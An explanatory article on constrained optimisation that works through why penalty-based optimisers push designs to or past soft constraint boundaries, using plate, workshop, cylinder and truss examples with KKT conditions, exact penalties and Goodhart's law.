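# Why optimisers push designs to the edge of soft constraints

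## Costs, constraints and penalty terms

Mathematical optimisation is the search for the best design among many. A formula or simulation scores each candidate, and a program called the optimiser changes the numbers that describe the design until the score stops improving. Engineers size wings, bridges and circuits this way, and machine-learning researchers train neural networks with the same family of methods. Nearly every practical problem also has requirements, such as that a wing must carry its load or a network must fit into a phone's memory.

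Optimised designs often meet a requirement with no margin. When breaking the requirement only adds a penalty to the objective, the design often violates it slightly. This can happen with a good optimiser and no bugs, because it follows from how people formulate the problem.

### The constrained problem

The design variables are the numbers that the optimiser may change. The objective is a single number that ranks one design above another, either a cost to make small or a reward to make large. It makes no difference which, since maximising a reward is the same as minimising its negative. A constraint is a requirement in the form of a function of the design variables. Martins and Ning (2022), in the textbook *Engineering Design Optimization*, write the usual sort as g(x) ≤ 0, where x stands for the design variables and g comes out positive when a design breaks the requirement. With f for the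 objective, the whole problem reads:

minimise f(x), subject to g(x) ≤ 0

The allowed region, or feasible region, is the set of designs that satisfy every constraint. Designs on its boundary meet a constraint exactly, so g(x) = 0. A constraint is active if the best design meets it exactly and inactive if the best design has room to spare. Deleting an inactive constraint would not change the answer.

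Consider a plate whose only design variable is its thickness, t. A thicker plate takes more material, so let the cost be t as well. The plate is strong enough when t is at least 1, in whatever unit is convenient. As a constrained problem:

minimise t, subject to 1 − t ≤ 0

The allowed region is every thickness from 1 upwards, and its boundary is the single point t = 1. Without the requirement, the problem has no sensible answer. Martins and Ning warn that a program minimising the weight of a real structure will arrive at negative thicknesses unless it is given a lower bound, because a negative thickness has a negative weight in the formula.

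The opposite mistake is to turn the requirement into the objective. An engineer who minimises the stress in a structure gets an overbuilt, heavy one. Minimising the weight while limiting the stress is usually closer to what the engineer wanted.

A hard constraint excludes any design that violates it, so a plate of thickness 0.99 is not a candidate, however much money it saves. A soft constraint allows the plate but adds a penalty to its cost. The choice between them depends more on the requirement than on the software. In *Position*, a paper on constraints in deep learning, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) recommend hard constraints for limits that nobody may trade away, and penalties for preferences or for quantities with no clear threshold. For instance, a model that exceeds its device's memory budget cannot be deployed, however accurate it is.

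### Gradient descent

Gradient descent is the basic method behind neural-network training. The gradient is the list of slopes of the objective, one for each design variable. The method takes a small step downhill, works out the slopes again at the new point, and repeats. One update is:

new x = old x − η × (gradient of f at old x)

Here η is the step size, a small positive number that the user picks. For the plate, the slope of the cost is 1 at every thickness. With a step size of 0.1, a plate of thickness 2 becomes 2 − 0.1 × 1 = 1.9, then 1.8, and so on. The rule doesn't include the requirement, so the thickness falls past 1, and later 0, at the same pace. A penalty deals with this by adding the requirement to the objective, which changes the slope.

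### Two different things called a penalty

One way to do it for the plate is to minimise

t + w × max(0, 1 − t)

The expression max(0, 1 − t) is the larger of zero and the shortfall in thickness. It is zero for a plate of thickness 1 or more, and 0.2 for a plate of thickness 0.8. The penalty weight w sets how much a unit of shortfall counts relative to a unit of cost. The term w × max(0, 1 − t) is called a hinge penalty because its graph is flat across the allowed region and bends upwards at the boundary. The penalty may also grow as the square of the shortfall, w × max(0, 1 − t)², which penalises small violations very lightly and large ones heavily. (Textbooks often write w/2 in front of the square, only to simplify the derivative.) Where gradient descent settles depends on both the weight and the shape of the penalty.

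The other way is to add the constraint function itself, without the max:

t + w × (1 − t)

Ramirez and colleagues call this fixed weighted-sum penalisation, shortened here to "fixed weighted sum". It slightly simplifies the hinge. The two formulas give the same penalty when the plate is too thin, but differ once it is thick enough. With a weight of 2, the penalties are as follows.

| Thickness | Hinge penalty | Squared hinge penalty | Fixed weighted sum |
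|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.08 | 0.4 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 3.0 | 0 | 0 | −4 |

The negative entries lower the total score being minimised. Under the fixed weighted sum, surplus strength lowers the score by 4 for a plate three times as thick as it needs to be, while under either hinge it has no effect. Overshooting the target also lowers the score when a neural network has to switch off at least half of its connections and the training objective simply adds a penalty for every connection still in use. Each removal continues to reduce the total penalty long after the network has met the target.

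A less obvious difference is that the required thickness has no effect on the optimiser's choice under a fixed weighted sum. Suppose the customer now wants a plate of thickness 2. The sum becomes t + w × (2 − t), which is the old formula plus w. Every plate's total rises by the same amount, so the optimiser still chooses the same plate. Ramirez and colleagues make the general point that the coefficient sets a trade-off between the objective and the constraint function, not the level that the design has to reach. A hinge penalty keeps that level as the point where its graph bends.

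Many disputes about "penalties" confuse these two formulas. In the full title of their paper, Ramirez and colleagues urge researchers to adopt constraints over fixed penalties. But they explicitly exempt classical methods that, like hinges, penalise only violations, and they call those methods principled. Conversely, a textbook theorem about hinge penalties gives no guarantee for a model trained on a fixed weighted sum. A fixed weighted sum is still reasonable when extra strength is worth having for its own sake.

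Engineers also use interior penalties, or barriers, which apply before the design violates a constraint and grow without limit as it nears the boundary from the allowed side. *Constrained Gradient-Based Optimization*, a later chapter of Martins and Ning's textbook, contrasts these with exterior penalties, which include the hinge.

### Why people use penalties

Penalties are attractive mainly because they turn a constrained problem into an unconstrained one, which any gradient method can handle. Someone training a neural network already has software that lowers a single number. Adding a penalty term to that number takes a line of code, whereas many constrained methods need more, such as a step that moves each new design back into the allowed region, or extra variables to track. Ramirez and colleagues, who argue against using penalties, concede these advantages. They add that the approach works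 for any differentiable problem, meaning one whose functions have slopes to follow, and that each training step takes hardly more computation than before.

The drawback of a penalty term is that somebody has to choose its weight, and the effect of that weight depends on the units of the objective. In the constrained problem, the plate's cost can be in pounds or pence, because multiplying the objective by a positive constant does not change the best design. In the penalised problem, switching to pence makes the cost a hundred times larger but leaves the penalty for a thin plate unchanged. Unless the weight is also multiplied by a hundred, the optimiser is solving a different problem.

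The classical answer is not to settle on one weight at all. Nocedal and Wright (2006), in *Penalty and Augmented Lagrangian Methods*, a chapter of their textbook on numerical optimisation, set out the procedure for a squared penalty:

1. Start with a modest weight and find, roughly, the design that minimises the penalised objective.
2. Raise the weight.
3. Minimise again, starting from the design just found, and carry on until the answer is good enough.

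One suggestion is to multiply the penalty weight by 1.5 if the last round took a lot of computation and by 10 if it took little. Starting with an enormous weight works badly because the penalised objective then rises very steeply across the boundary while staying comparatively flat along it, and most algorithms make poor progress on a surface of that shape.

According to *Constrained Gradient-Based Optimization*, specialists in gradient-based engineering design have since adopted better methods, although penalties remain common with optimisers that do not use gradients. Deep learning researchers commonly keep one fixed weight for the whole training run and apply it to the constraint function itself, without the staged increases or the hinge.

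### Proxy objectives and Goodhart's law

In the plate example, the formulas give cost and strength exactly, but formulas seldom capture real objectives so well. The true objective is what the designer wants, even if nobody can write it down or measure it. A proxy objective is a number that stands in for the true objective without fully capturing it. Martins and Ning give the example of minimising a vehicle's weight, which sounds sensible but can produce a vehicle that costs too much to build. They warn that an optimiser "tends to exploit any weaknesses" in how the designer formulated the problem. A constraint can also be a proxy. For the plate, "t is at least 1" stands in for "this plate will hold", and someone had to work out that the limit should be 1.

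Goodhart's law is the best-known statement about proxies. Writing about British monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) credit Keith Hoskin with the more familiar reformulation, that a measure ceases to be a good measure once it becomes a target, and Marilyn Strathern with popularising it.

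The law covers several different failures. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four:

- Regressional: selecting for a high score on an imperfect proxy also selects for error in the proxy's favour.
- Extremal: selection pushes the system out of the range in which the proxy tracked the goal.
- Causal: the act of intervening breaks the link between the proxy and the goal.
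- Adversarial: other people or agents, with aims of their own, exploit the choice of proxy.

Regressional and extremal failures are the most relevant to designs at the edge of a constraint, because selection alone can produce them, even if nobody games the measure and the search doesn't change how the world works.

In Manheim and Garrabrant's simplest model of the regressional case, the proxy is the goal plus a random error that averages zero. A design with a very high proxy score probably has both a high goal score and a lucky error. Suppose the goal and the error are independent and follow bell curves with the same spread. Then a design that scores 10 points above average on the proxy is expected to be only 5 points above average on the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable for any inexact measure.

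The extremal case arises when a proxy is based on a limited range of observations. A simple curve may fit every observation well because the terms it leaves out are tiny in the observed range. Selecting designs by that curve then moves towards those for which the missing terms are large. Manheim and Garrabrant also mention wind gauges that read too low once the wind exceeds the speed they can handle, so a relationship between measured wind and damage that held in ordinary weather will not hold in a severe storm. Optimisers are particularly prone to this problem because people use them to find designs unlike those already tried.

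*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a forum post responding to Garrabrant's earlier version of the scheme, argues that the regressional case doesn't belong on the list because it is just the ordinary error of an imperfect measure. Height is an imperfect guide to basketball ability, but if taller players are still better on average at the top of the range, the relationship hasn't collapsed. This seems right as a point about the name. In Manheim and Garrabrant's own model, the goal still rises with the proxy. Majka and El-Mhamdi, who treat the question formally, use "benign" for a closely related case in which the correlation between proxy and goal fades among the highest scorers but the goal keeps improving.

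An error that is benign on average can still do harm at a limit. If a test overstates a plate's strength, the error matters little when the plate is twice as thick as it needs to be, but a great deal when the plate has only the required thickness.

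## Why the cheapest allowed design usually lies on the boundary

The cheapest plate that meets the requirement has a thickness of exactly 1, because any thicker plate could lose some material and still be strong enough. Under simple conditions, the same reasoning applies to problems with many variables and complicated requirements.

### The boundary argument

A local minimum of the objective f is a design where f is no higher than at any nearby design. If f has no local minimum strictly inside the allowed region and the constraint function g is continuous, then the cheapest allowed design, if one exists, lies on the boundary.

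Suppose, for contradiction, that the cheapest allowed design, x*, lies strictly inside the region, so that g(x*) < 0. Because g is continuous, it is also negative for every design close enough to x*, so all of those designs are allowed. None of them is cheaper than x*, so x* is a local minimum strictly inside the region. This contradicts the assumption that there are no such minima, so g(x*) = 0.

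A design can't minimise the objective if every constraint has room to spare and the gradient isn't zero. *Constrained Gradient-Based Optimization* points out that a constraint with room to spare permits a small enough step in any direction. A small gradient descent step with step size η therefore gives another allowed design and lowers the objective by about η times the squared length of the gradient. So if the gradient isn't zero at the best allowed design, at least one constraint must be active there, meaning it has no room to spare, though the argument doesn't show which one.

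This holds however the optimiser searches. *Constrained Optimization*, a textbook chapter on structural design, describes a "feasible directions" method that balances reducing the cost against staying clear of the limits at each step. Even this method continues until no small allowed step lowers the cost.

According to the same chapter, the minimum is on the boundary in most practical problems, since otherwise the engineer could delete the inequality constraints without changing the answer. Strictly, deleting them is only safe when the objective has a single valley. With several valleys, a limit that has slack at the chosen design may still exclude a better design further away. *Quantile-based optimization under uncertainties using adaptive Kriging surrogate models* (Moustapha, Sudret and colleagues, 2016), which minimises the mass of car-body parts, also states that the optimum "usually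 lies at the boundary". Both claims are generalisations from experience rather than counts of real problems. They are plausible partly because of how people choose constraints. An engineer who minimises weight sets a strength limit because lighter structures tend to be weaker.

Schoenauer and Michalewicz, in *Evolutionary Computation at the Edge of Feasibility*, used this pattern to design a search method that generated candidates only on the boundary. One test was to maximise a difficult function of 20 variables whose product had to be at least 0.75. An earlier genetic algorithm with a penalty function had reached values of about 0.76 after 20,000 evaluations. The boundary search reached 0.80 in every run, though it may have used several times as many evaluations.

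### The Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions

The Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, named after three mathematicians, turn the boundary argument into equations. For a single requirement g(x) ≤ 0, they state that the best design x* comes with a number λ, the Lagrange multiplier, such that:

1. gradient of f + λ × gradient of g = 0
2. g(x*) ≤ 0
3. λ ≥ 0
4. λ × g(x*) = 0

There is one technical proviso: if the constraint is active, the gradient of g must not be zero at x*.

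Condition 2 repeats the requirement. Conditions 1 and 3 together mean that, when λ is positive, the two gradients point in opposite directions. Any small step that lowers the cost then raises g and leaves the allowed region. In *Activity Analysis*, Williams and Cagan (1994) describe such a point as one where the constraints block every "down hill" direction.

Condition 4, complementary slackness, requires the product of the multiplier λ and the constraint function to be zero, so either the constraint is active or λ is zero. If the constraint has slack, λ must be zero, and condition 1 reduces to the usual condition for an unconstrained minimum, that the gradient of f is zero.

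For the plate, f = t has slope 1 and g = 1 − t has slope −1. Condition 1 becomes 1 − λ = 0, so λ = 1. Since λ isn't zero, condition 4 requires 1 − t = 0, which gives t = 1.

The multiplier also measures how much the best cost falls when a requirement is loosened. Suppose the engineer loosens the requirement slightly, from g(x) ≤ 0 to g(x) ≤ c. The best design can now shift until g has risen by c. By condition 1, f changes by −λ times the change in g, so the best cost falls by about λ × c. If the plate may be 0.1 thinner, it costs 0.1 less. *Constrained Optimization* calls the multiplier a "marginal price", the extra cost of making a requirement slightly harder to meet. It can't be negative because a stricter requirement only removes candidates, which cannot make the cheapest one cheaper.

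For nonlinear problems, the multiplier only approximates how much the best result improves when a limit is relaxed by one unit. The chapter gives the example of minimising x₁ + x₂ + x₃ when x₁² + x₂² may not exceed 8 and x₃ must be at least 4. The best design is (−2, −2, 4), with a total of 0. The multiplier on the first limit is 0.25, so raising that limit from 8 to 9 should lower the total by 0.25. Solving the problem again gives a reduction of about 0.24.

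A design can satisfy the KKT conditions without being the best design or even a local minimum. In another of the chapter's examples, several points satisfy them but only one is a minimum. In convex problems, where both the objective and the allowed region have a bowl-like shape, any design that satisfies them is the best overall.

### A worked example with two limits

Suppose a workshop makes x batches of one product and y of another, with a profit of 3 on each batch of the first and 2 on each batch of the second. Every batch takes a day, and there are 4 days. The first product also needs a special material, and the workshop has enough for 3 batches. Fractions of a batch are fine. The problem is:

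maximise 3x + 2y, subject to x + y ≤ 4, x ≤ 3, x ≥ 0, y ≥ 0

Profit rises with both x and y, so no interior plan can be the best. Profit changes at a constant rate along each straight edge of the allowed region, so moving one way along the edge improves the plan, or at least doesn't worsen it, until the edge ends at a corner. We therefore only need to check the corners.

| Corner (x, y) | Profit |
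|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 |
| (3, 0) | 9 |
| (0, 4) | 8 |
| (3, 1) | 11 |

The best plan is (3, 1), where the workshop runs out of both days and material. Let λ₁ be the price of a day and λ₂ the price of enough material for one batch of the first product. Both x and y are positive, so the other two constraints have slack and their prices are zero. A batch of the second product uses only a day and earns 2, so λ₁ = 2. A batch of the first product also uses material and earns 3, so λ₁ + λ₂ = 3 and λ₂ = 1.

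We can also use these prices to prove that no plan can make more profit. Profit is 3x + 2y, which equals 2(x + y) + x. The limits cap x + y at 4 and x at 3, so profit is at most 2 × 4 + 3 = 11.

With 5 days instead of 4, the best plan becomes (3, 2) and the profit rises by 2 to 13. The extra day goes to the second product, which is less profitable, because there is no material left for the first. Extra material for one more batch of the first product allows the plan (4, 0), but the profit rises by only 1 to 12 because the workshop has to give up a batch of the second product to use it.

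More material after that is worth nothing, because there are only 4 days to use it. Prices generally hold only over a range. In a similar problem from an MIT OpenCourseWare tutorial, a firm sells slingshot kits and stone shields. One extra day for gathering stones raises its profit from 160 to 170 shekels, but the price of 10 shekels a day applies only to changes of up to one day in either direction. Past that point, a different limit determines the answer.

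The best corner can also stay the same when the objective changes a lot, while a small change in a limit can move it. The workshop's best plan stays at (3, 1) if the profit on the first product rises from 3 to 30, or falls to 2.5. In the tutorial, the firm's plan stays the same for any profit on a pack of shields between 45 and 60 shekels. But miscounting the days by half a day makes the workshop's plan wrong by half a batch.

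### Why several limits are often active at once

A design with three free variables can change in three independent ways. Once one constraint becomes active, the design can usually still move along that boundary in two independent ways, and if either lowers the cost, the search continues until it meets another constraint. At a third active constraint, there may be no freedom left. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Design Optimization* says that optimal designs lie where several active constraints meet "often, but not always". According to Papalambros (1993), early, simplified design models often have as many active constraints as design variables.

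Williams and Cagan illustrate this with a hydraulic cylinder that must deliver at least 1,000 pounds of force and weigh as little as possible. The design's five quantities are inside diameter, wall thickness, pressure, force and the stress in the wall. Two equations link these, so only three can be chosen freely. The wall must be at least 0.05 inches thick, the pressure can be at most 1,000 pounds per square inch, and the stress can be at most 30,000 pounds per square inch.

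A narrower cylinder is lighter but delivers less force, so the lightest design delivers only the minimum force. Higher pressure makes up for a smaller diameter, so the pressure rises to its maximum. A thinner wall also saves weight, so the thickness falls to its minimum. Those three limits fix the design, with an inside diameter of about 1.13 inches. The stress is roughly 11,300 pounds per square inch, well under its limit, because the wall reaches its minimum thickness first. Williams and Cagan narrowed the possible combinations of limits to two, including this one, using only the direction in which each quantity affects the others. A numerical search of the full problem took 46.3 seconds, compared with 8.1 seconds when they set the three quantities to their limits in advance.

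Curved constraints can stop the process earlier. *Constrained Optimization* designs a four-bar truss with two variables, the cross-sections of the bars in scaled units. It limits the stress in the bars and how far the end of the truss may move under load. The stress limits alone would allow cross-sections of 5.73 and 7.17, but the end of that truss would move too far. The lightest acceptable truss has 9.464 for both, and its end moves exactly as far as allowed. The boundary of the movement limit is a curve, and the weight is lowest partway along it, before either stress limit is reached.

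### Gradient descent on the plate

The argument so far concerns the best design under a hard constraint. If a penalty replaces the constraint, gradient descent still ends up near that design, and it doesn't slow down as it approaches. For the plate with a hinge penalty of weight 2, the quantity to minimise is t + 2 × max(0, 1 − t). Suppose gradient descent starts at t = 2 with a step size of 0.1.

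Above a thickness of 1, the penalty adds no slope, so the plate thins by 0.1 a step, as it did without a penalty, and reaches 1.0 after ten steps. The slope is the same at 1.1 as at 1.9, so it doesn't indicate how near the limit is. *Constrained Gradient-Based Optimization* shows the same thing in two dimensions, where the penalised objective has the same contours as the original inside the allowed region.

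Below a thickness of 1, the penalty adds a slope of −2, so the total slope is 1 − 2 = −1 and gradient descent thickens the plate again. At exactly 1, the hinge bends, so it has no single slope. If the program treats the penalty's slope there as zero, the next step reduces the thickness to 0.9, the one after returns it to 1.0, and it keeps alternating between the two. Smaller steps keep the thickness closer to 1.

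A squared hinge replaces the bend with a gradual rise. Its slope is zero on the boundary and grows with the shortfall, so it can't offset the slope of the cost until the plate is already somewhat too thin. Gradient descent settles where the two slopes cancel, which is KKT condition 1 with the penalty's growth rate in place of λ. That rate is zero at zero violation, so a squared hinge leaves some violation whenever λ is positive at the constrained optimum.

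### When the best design is not on the boundary

The objective may have a minimum inside the allowed region. Suppose very thin plates are expensive to roll, so that a plate of thickness t costs t + 4/t. The cost is lowest at t = 2, twice the required thickness, and the strength requirement does not affect the result. If the customer then raises the required thickness to exactly 2, the constraint becomes active but its shadow price is still zero, since relaxing it slightly would save nothing. *Mathematical methods for economic theory* notes that the KKT conditions permit this, because complementary slackness requires at least one of the shadow price and the slack to be zero, and both can be.

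A design on the boundary often still has slack in some requirements. The hydraulic cylinder, for example, has a comfortable margin on its stress limit but none on three other limits, which a designer who checked only stress might miss.

An optimiser can also leave a margin by stopping too soon. After five steps of gradient descent, the plate is 1.5 thick and has a margin of 0.5. This margin comes from the number of steps rather than the strength requirement, and a longer run would remove it.

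Some objectives go flat once they reach a target. If a supplier charges the same for every plate up to 1.5 thick, all thicknesses from 1 to 1.5 tie for cheapest. Gradient descent from t = 2 stops at about 1.5, where the slope vanishes. The boundary argument doesn't apply here, because every thickness between 1 and 1.5 is a local minimum, with no cheaper neighbour.

Finally, the argument holds only if the design can be changed in small steps. If the minimum allowed thickness is 1 but plates come only in thicknesses of 0.8, 1.2 and 1.6, the cheapest allowed plate is 1.2 thick, and the extra 0.2 is there only because nobody sells a plate of exactly 1.

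## How the shape and weight of a penalty set the distance from the boundary

Depending on its shape, a penalty can leave the plate slightly too thin, exactly thick enough or slightly too thick. The problem is simple enough that each case has an exact solution.

### The plate under three penalties

Take the squared hinge first, in the textbook form with a half in front. The quantity to minimise is

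t + (w/2) × max(0, 1 − t)²

Below a thickness of 1 the slope is 1 − w × (1 − t), which reaches zero when the shortfall 1 − t equals 1/w. The minimum is therefore at

t = 1 − 1/w

A weight of 10 gives a thickness of 0.90, and a weight of 100 gives 0.99. No finite weight gives a thickness of 1, because a small enough shortfall always saves more in material than it adds in penalty. At a weight of 10, for example, the plate of thickness 0.90 saves 0.1 in material and adds a penalty of 5 × 0.1² = 0.05.

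With the linear hinge, t + w × max(0, 1 − t), the slope is 1 − w at every thickness below 1. If w is less than 1, thinning the plate always lowers the total, so the thickness falls to 0, the lowest physically possible value. If w is more than 1, the total rises in both directions from t = 1, so the minimum is exactly there, and raising the weight from 1.1 to 1,000 doesn't move the minimum. If w is exactly 1, every thickness from 0 to 1 gives the same total.

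A barrier works from the other side. In its logarithmic form, the quantity to minimise is

t − e × ln(t − 1)

Here ln is the natural logarithm and e is the barrier's strength, a small positive number that the user picks (not the base of the logarithm). The slope is 1 − e/(t − 1), which is zero at t = 1 + e, so a barrier of strength 0.01 gives a thickness of 1.01.

| Weight w | Squared hinge | Linear hinge | Barrier of strength 1/w |
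|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 1 | 1.01 |

### The general rules

The same calculation works for any cost f and any requirement g(x) ≤ 0. The penalised design settles where the first KKT condition holds with the penalty's growth rate in place of the multiplier λ, and each shape of penalty reaches the rate λ at a different place:

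- The squared hinge grows at the rate w × violation, so the violation is about λ/w.
- The linear hinge has a growth rate of 0 inside the allowed region and w outside. At the bend, any rate in between can balance the slope of the cost, so when w is larger than λ the design settles exactly on the boundary.
- The logarithmic barrier, −e × ln(−g), grows at the rate e/slack, so the slack is about e/λ.

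For the plate, λ is 1 and the rules are exact because the cost is linear in t. In general they are approximations, because the slope of the cost differs slightly between the penalised design and the constrained one. If the plate cost t² instead of t, the multiplier would be 2. A squared hinge of weight 10 would then produce a violation of 0.167, while the rule gives 0.2. At a weight of 100, the violation would be 0.0196, while the rule gives 0.02.

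Izmailov and Solodov (2022) prove in *Convergence Rate Estimates for Penalty Methods Revisited* that, under fairly mild conditions, the distance between the penalised design and the constrained one shrinks at least as fast as 1/w, where w is the penalty weight. One of the conditions is that the problem has only one possible set of multipliers. Without that condition, the distance may shrink only as 1/√w, so getting ten times closer can take a weight a hundred times larger.

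A penalty can also grow as another power of the violation. If the power q is above 1, the violation shrinks at least as fast as (1/w)^(1/(q − 1)) as the weight w grows. If the power is 1 or less, the penalised design is the same as the constrained one once the weight is large enough. For the plate, with a weight of 10 and no factor of ½ in the penalty, penalising the cube of the shortfall leaves it 0.18 too thin, compared with 0.05 for the square and only 0.004 for a power of 1.5. The shortfall is smaller for powers closer to 1 because the penalty rises more steeply just past the boundary.

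When several requirements have squared hinge penalties, the optimiser goes furthest over the limits that are most valuable to relax. In the workshop with 4 days and material for 3 batches, an extra day would add 2 to the profit, and material for an extra batch would add 1. If squared hinges of weight 10 replace both limits, the best plan becomes 3.1 batches of the first product and 1.1 of the second. This takes 4.2 days and material for 3.1 batches, which exceeds the limits by 0.2 and 0.1. The calculated profit is 11.5, but the workshop can't carry out the plan.

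Barriers have a similar weakness. Their slack is e/λ, so a requirement that greatly worsens the objective gets little slack, and one that barely affects it gets plenty. This slack is a poor margin against error, which should depend on how uncertain the requirement is.

### Exact penalties

An exact penalty gives the constrained answer at a finite weight. The linear hinge is the classic example. Han and Mangasarian (1979), in *Exact Penalty Functions in Nonlinear Programming*, worked out how large the weight has to be for a family of such penalties.

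For a convex problem with one requirement, the proof is short. Let x* be the best allowed design and λ its multiplier. If at least one design meets the requirement with room to spare, convexity guarantees that, for every design x,

f(x) + λ × g(x) ≥ f(x*)

A design that breaks the requirement can lower the original objective below its value at x* by at most λ times the violation. If the penalty is w times the violation, and w is larger than λ, then every violating design has a higher penalised objective than x*. Allowed designs have no penalty, and none has a lower original objective than x*. So x* minimises the penalised objective, and any other design that ties with it also solves the constrained problem.

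With several requirements, the threshold depends on how the penalty combines the violations. Han and Mangasarian measure them with a norm, which is a rule for giving a list of numbers a single size. The weight must then exceed the dual norm of the multipliers. The dual norm is the most that violations of total size 1 could save at the prices the multipliers set. For the workshop, overrunning by a days and b batches' worth of material raises the profit by at most 2a + b, which gives these thresholds:

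| How the penalty combines violations | The weight must exceed | For the workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Adds them up | the largest multiplier | 2 |
| Takes the square root of the sum of squares | the square root of the sum of squared multipliers | about 2.24 |
| Counts only the largest | the sum of the multipliers | 3 |

The last threshold is the highest because a plan can overrun both limits by one unit and be penalised for only one of them. A weight below the threshold can lead to something much worse than a small overrun. Suppose the penalty adds up the violations with a weight of 1.8. The material limit still holds, but each extra batch of the second product earns 2 and adds only 1.8 in penalty for the extra day. Every extra batch improves the total, so the "best" plan needs infinitely many days.

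When the weight exactly equals the threshold, the constrained answer is still a solution. *Inverse Optimal Control with Constraint Relaxation* (2025), which is about inferring a cost function from demonstrations of good behaviour, relies on this fact. Other solutions may tie with the constrained answer, as the plate shows at a weight of 1.

Han and Mangasarian rule out the squared hinge because its slope is zero at the boundary. Any penalty that is flat across the allowed region and smooth at its edge also has zero slope there, so rounding off the bend in a linear hinge to help the optimiser makes the penalty inexact. Adding a squared term to the linear one keeps the penalty exact, since the linear term still provides the slope at the boundary.

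Without convexity, the guarantee is weaker. Han and Mangasarian show that, under an additional condition on curvature, a weight above the threshold makes the constrained design a local minimum of the penalised objective. A much better total may exist elsewhere. Suppose bulk discounts make the plate cost √t. The slope of the cost at t = 1 is 0.5, so the multiplier is 0.5, and a linear hinge of weight 0.6 does make t = 1 a local minimum, with a total of 1. But a plate of thickness 0 costs nothing and adds a penalty of only 0.6. The weight has to exceed 1 before the required thickness wins overall. (With a fixed weighted sum, no weight would work here.)

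This matters for neural networks, whose training objectives are not convex. *Beyond Distribution Matching* (2026), a paper on supervised fine-tuning (further training on example answers), states the theorem with a separate weight for each constraint. It explicitly assumes that the inequality from the proof holds for every possible setting of the model's parameters, which would be very hard to check for a large network.

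### The weight as an exchange rate

If a small violation reduces the objective by more than a linear hinge penalty adds, the optimiser violates the requirement. It continues until further violation would add as much penalty as it removes from the rest of the objective, or until another limit stops it. Suppose a plate's thickness t should be at least 1. If the objective without the penalty is t, each equal step of thinning gives the same reduction, so any penalty weight below 1 lets the thickness fall to zero. If the objective is t², the reduction shrinks as the plate gets thinner, so a weight of 1 gives a thickness of 0.5 and a weight of 1.9 gives 0.95. Any weight of 2 or more gives exactly 1.

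Sometimes violating the constraint has a real price. If the customer accepts thin plates at a discount of 0.5 per unit of shortfall, then 0.5 is the right weight and the thin plate is the right design. Usually nobody has such a price in mind, and the weight only has to be high enough to enforce the requirement. The weight needed depends on the multiplier, which nobody knows before solving the constrained problem.

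A squared hinge can be used to estimate λ. It leaves a violation of about λ/w, so multiplying the violation by the weight gives an approximate λ. For the plate whose cost is t², the estimate is 1.67 at weight 10 and 1.96 at weight 100, against a true value of 2. A linear hinge of weight 3 would then be safe. According to Izmailov and Solodov, specialists now rarely use squared penalties to solve a problem directly, but the estimates are still useful as starting points for other methods.

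An estimate of the multiplier applies only to the problem it came from. Switching the cost from pounds to pence raises the multiplier from 1 to 100, so a linear hinge of weight 2 is no longer strong enough to enforce the requirement. Measuring the shortfall in thousandths of the original unit makes each violation numerically a thousand times larger, so a weight of 2 becomes as strict as 2,000 was before.

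Real changes in the objective also affect the distance from the boundary. Suppose the price of steel triples, so that the plate costs 3t and the multiplier is 3. Under a linear hinge of weight 2, the optimal thickness falls from exactly the required value to zero. Under a squared hinge of weight 100, it falls only from 0.99 to 0.97. The linear hinge is exact when its weight is above the threshold but can fail completely below it. The squared hinge always leaves some error, which grows gradually as the multiplier rises.

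### Why the weight can't simply be enormous

When the multiplier is unknown, choosing a weight so large that it must be enough works in theory for both hinges, but a gradient method then has trouble finding the minimum.

On the thin side of the boundary, the squared hinge has a curvature of w, so its slope changes by w per unit of thickness. Each step of gradient descent there multiplies the plate's distance from its final thickness by 1 − η × w, where η is the step size. The distance shrinks only if η is below 2/w, which is 0.02 for a weight of 100. Starting from a thickness of 2 with a step size of 0.01, the plate reaches 0.99 and stays there. With a step size of 0.03, it reaches 1.01 and then alternates between 0.98 and 1.01 forever.

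Small steps slow progress inside the allowed region, where the slope is still only 1 and each step thins the plate by η. At a weight of 10,000, the step size must be below 0.0002, so thinning the plate from 2 to 1 takes more than 5,000 steps. Increasing the weight also brings smaller and smaller gains. Going from 10 to 100 thickens the final plate by 0.09, and going from 100 to 1,000 thickens it by only 0.009. Each of these increases requires steps ten times smaller.

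In problems with many variables, numerical analysts call this ill-conditioning. Cartis's *Lecture 12*, from an Oxford course on optimisation, covers constraints that must hold as equations. As the weight grows, the curvature grows in proportion in as many directions as there are constraints, and levels off in the rest. Suppose the plate has a second variable whose cost has a curvature of 1. A weight of 100 permits a step size of at most 0.02, and at that size it takes about 230 steps to reduce the error in that variable a hundredfold. With a weight of 10,000, the steps must be smaller and it takes about 23,000 of them.

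Newton's method avoids much of this difficulty because it uses the curvature to scale each step. Cartis shows how to rewrite the method's equations with an extra variable so that a large weight does not spoil their accuracy. The difficulty is therefore most serious for plain gradient descent.

A barrier has the same problem near the boundary. At strength e, the curvature at the plate's final thickness is 1/e, so the step size has to stay below 2e. For both the squared hinge and the barrier, the distance from the boundary times the curvature is about λ when g changes at unit rate, as it does for the plate, so halving the distance doubles the curvature. A barrier also fails if a step crosses the boundary. With a strength of 0.01 and a step size of 0.1, a plate of thickness 1.05 moves to 0.97, where the logarithm is undefined.

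The linear hinge has no curvature to limit the step, but the design jumps back and forth across the limit, as it did earlier with a weight of 2. With a weight of 5 and a step size of 0.01, each step from a thickness of 1 or more thins the plate by 0.01, and each step from below 1 adds 0.04. The thickness runs through

1.00, 0.99, 1.03, 1.02, 1.01, 1.00, 0.99, …

The penalty acts on one step in five with a slope of 5, so its average slope is 1, which is the multiplier. A larger weight makes the jumps bigger and rarer. With a weight of 500, the step from 0.99 lands at 5.98, nearly six times the required thickness, and returning to 0.99 takes another 499 steps. Whether the final design meets the requirement depends on when the run stops. Shrinking the step size during the run narrows the band, but a larger weight requires a smaller step size for the same band.

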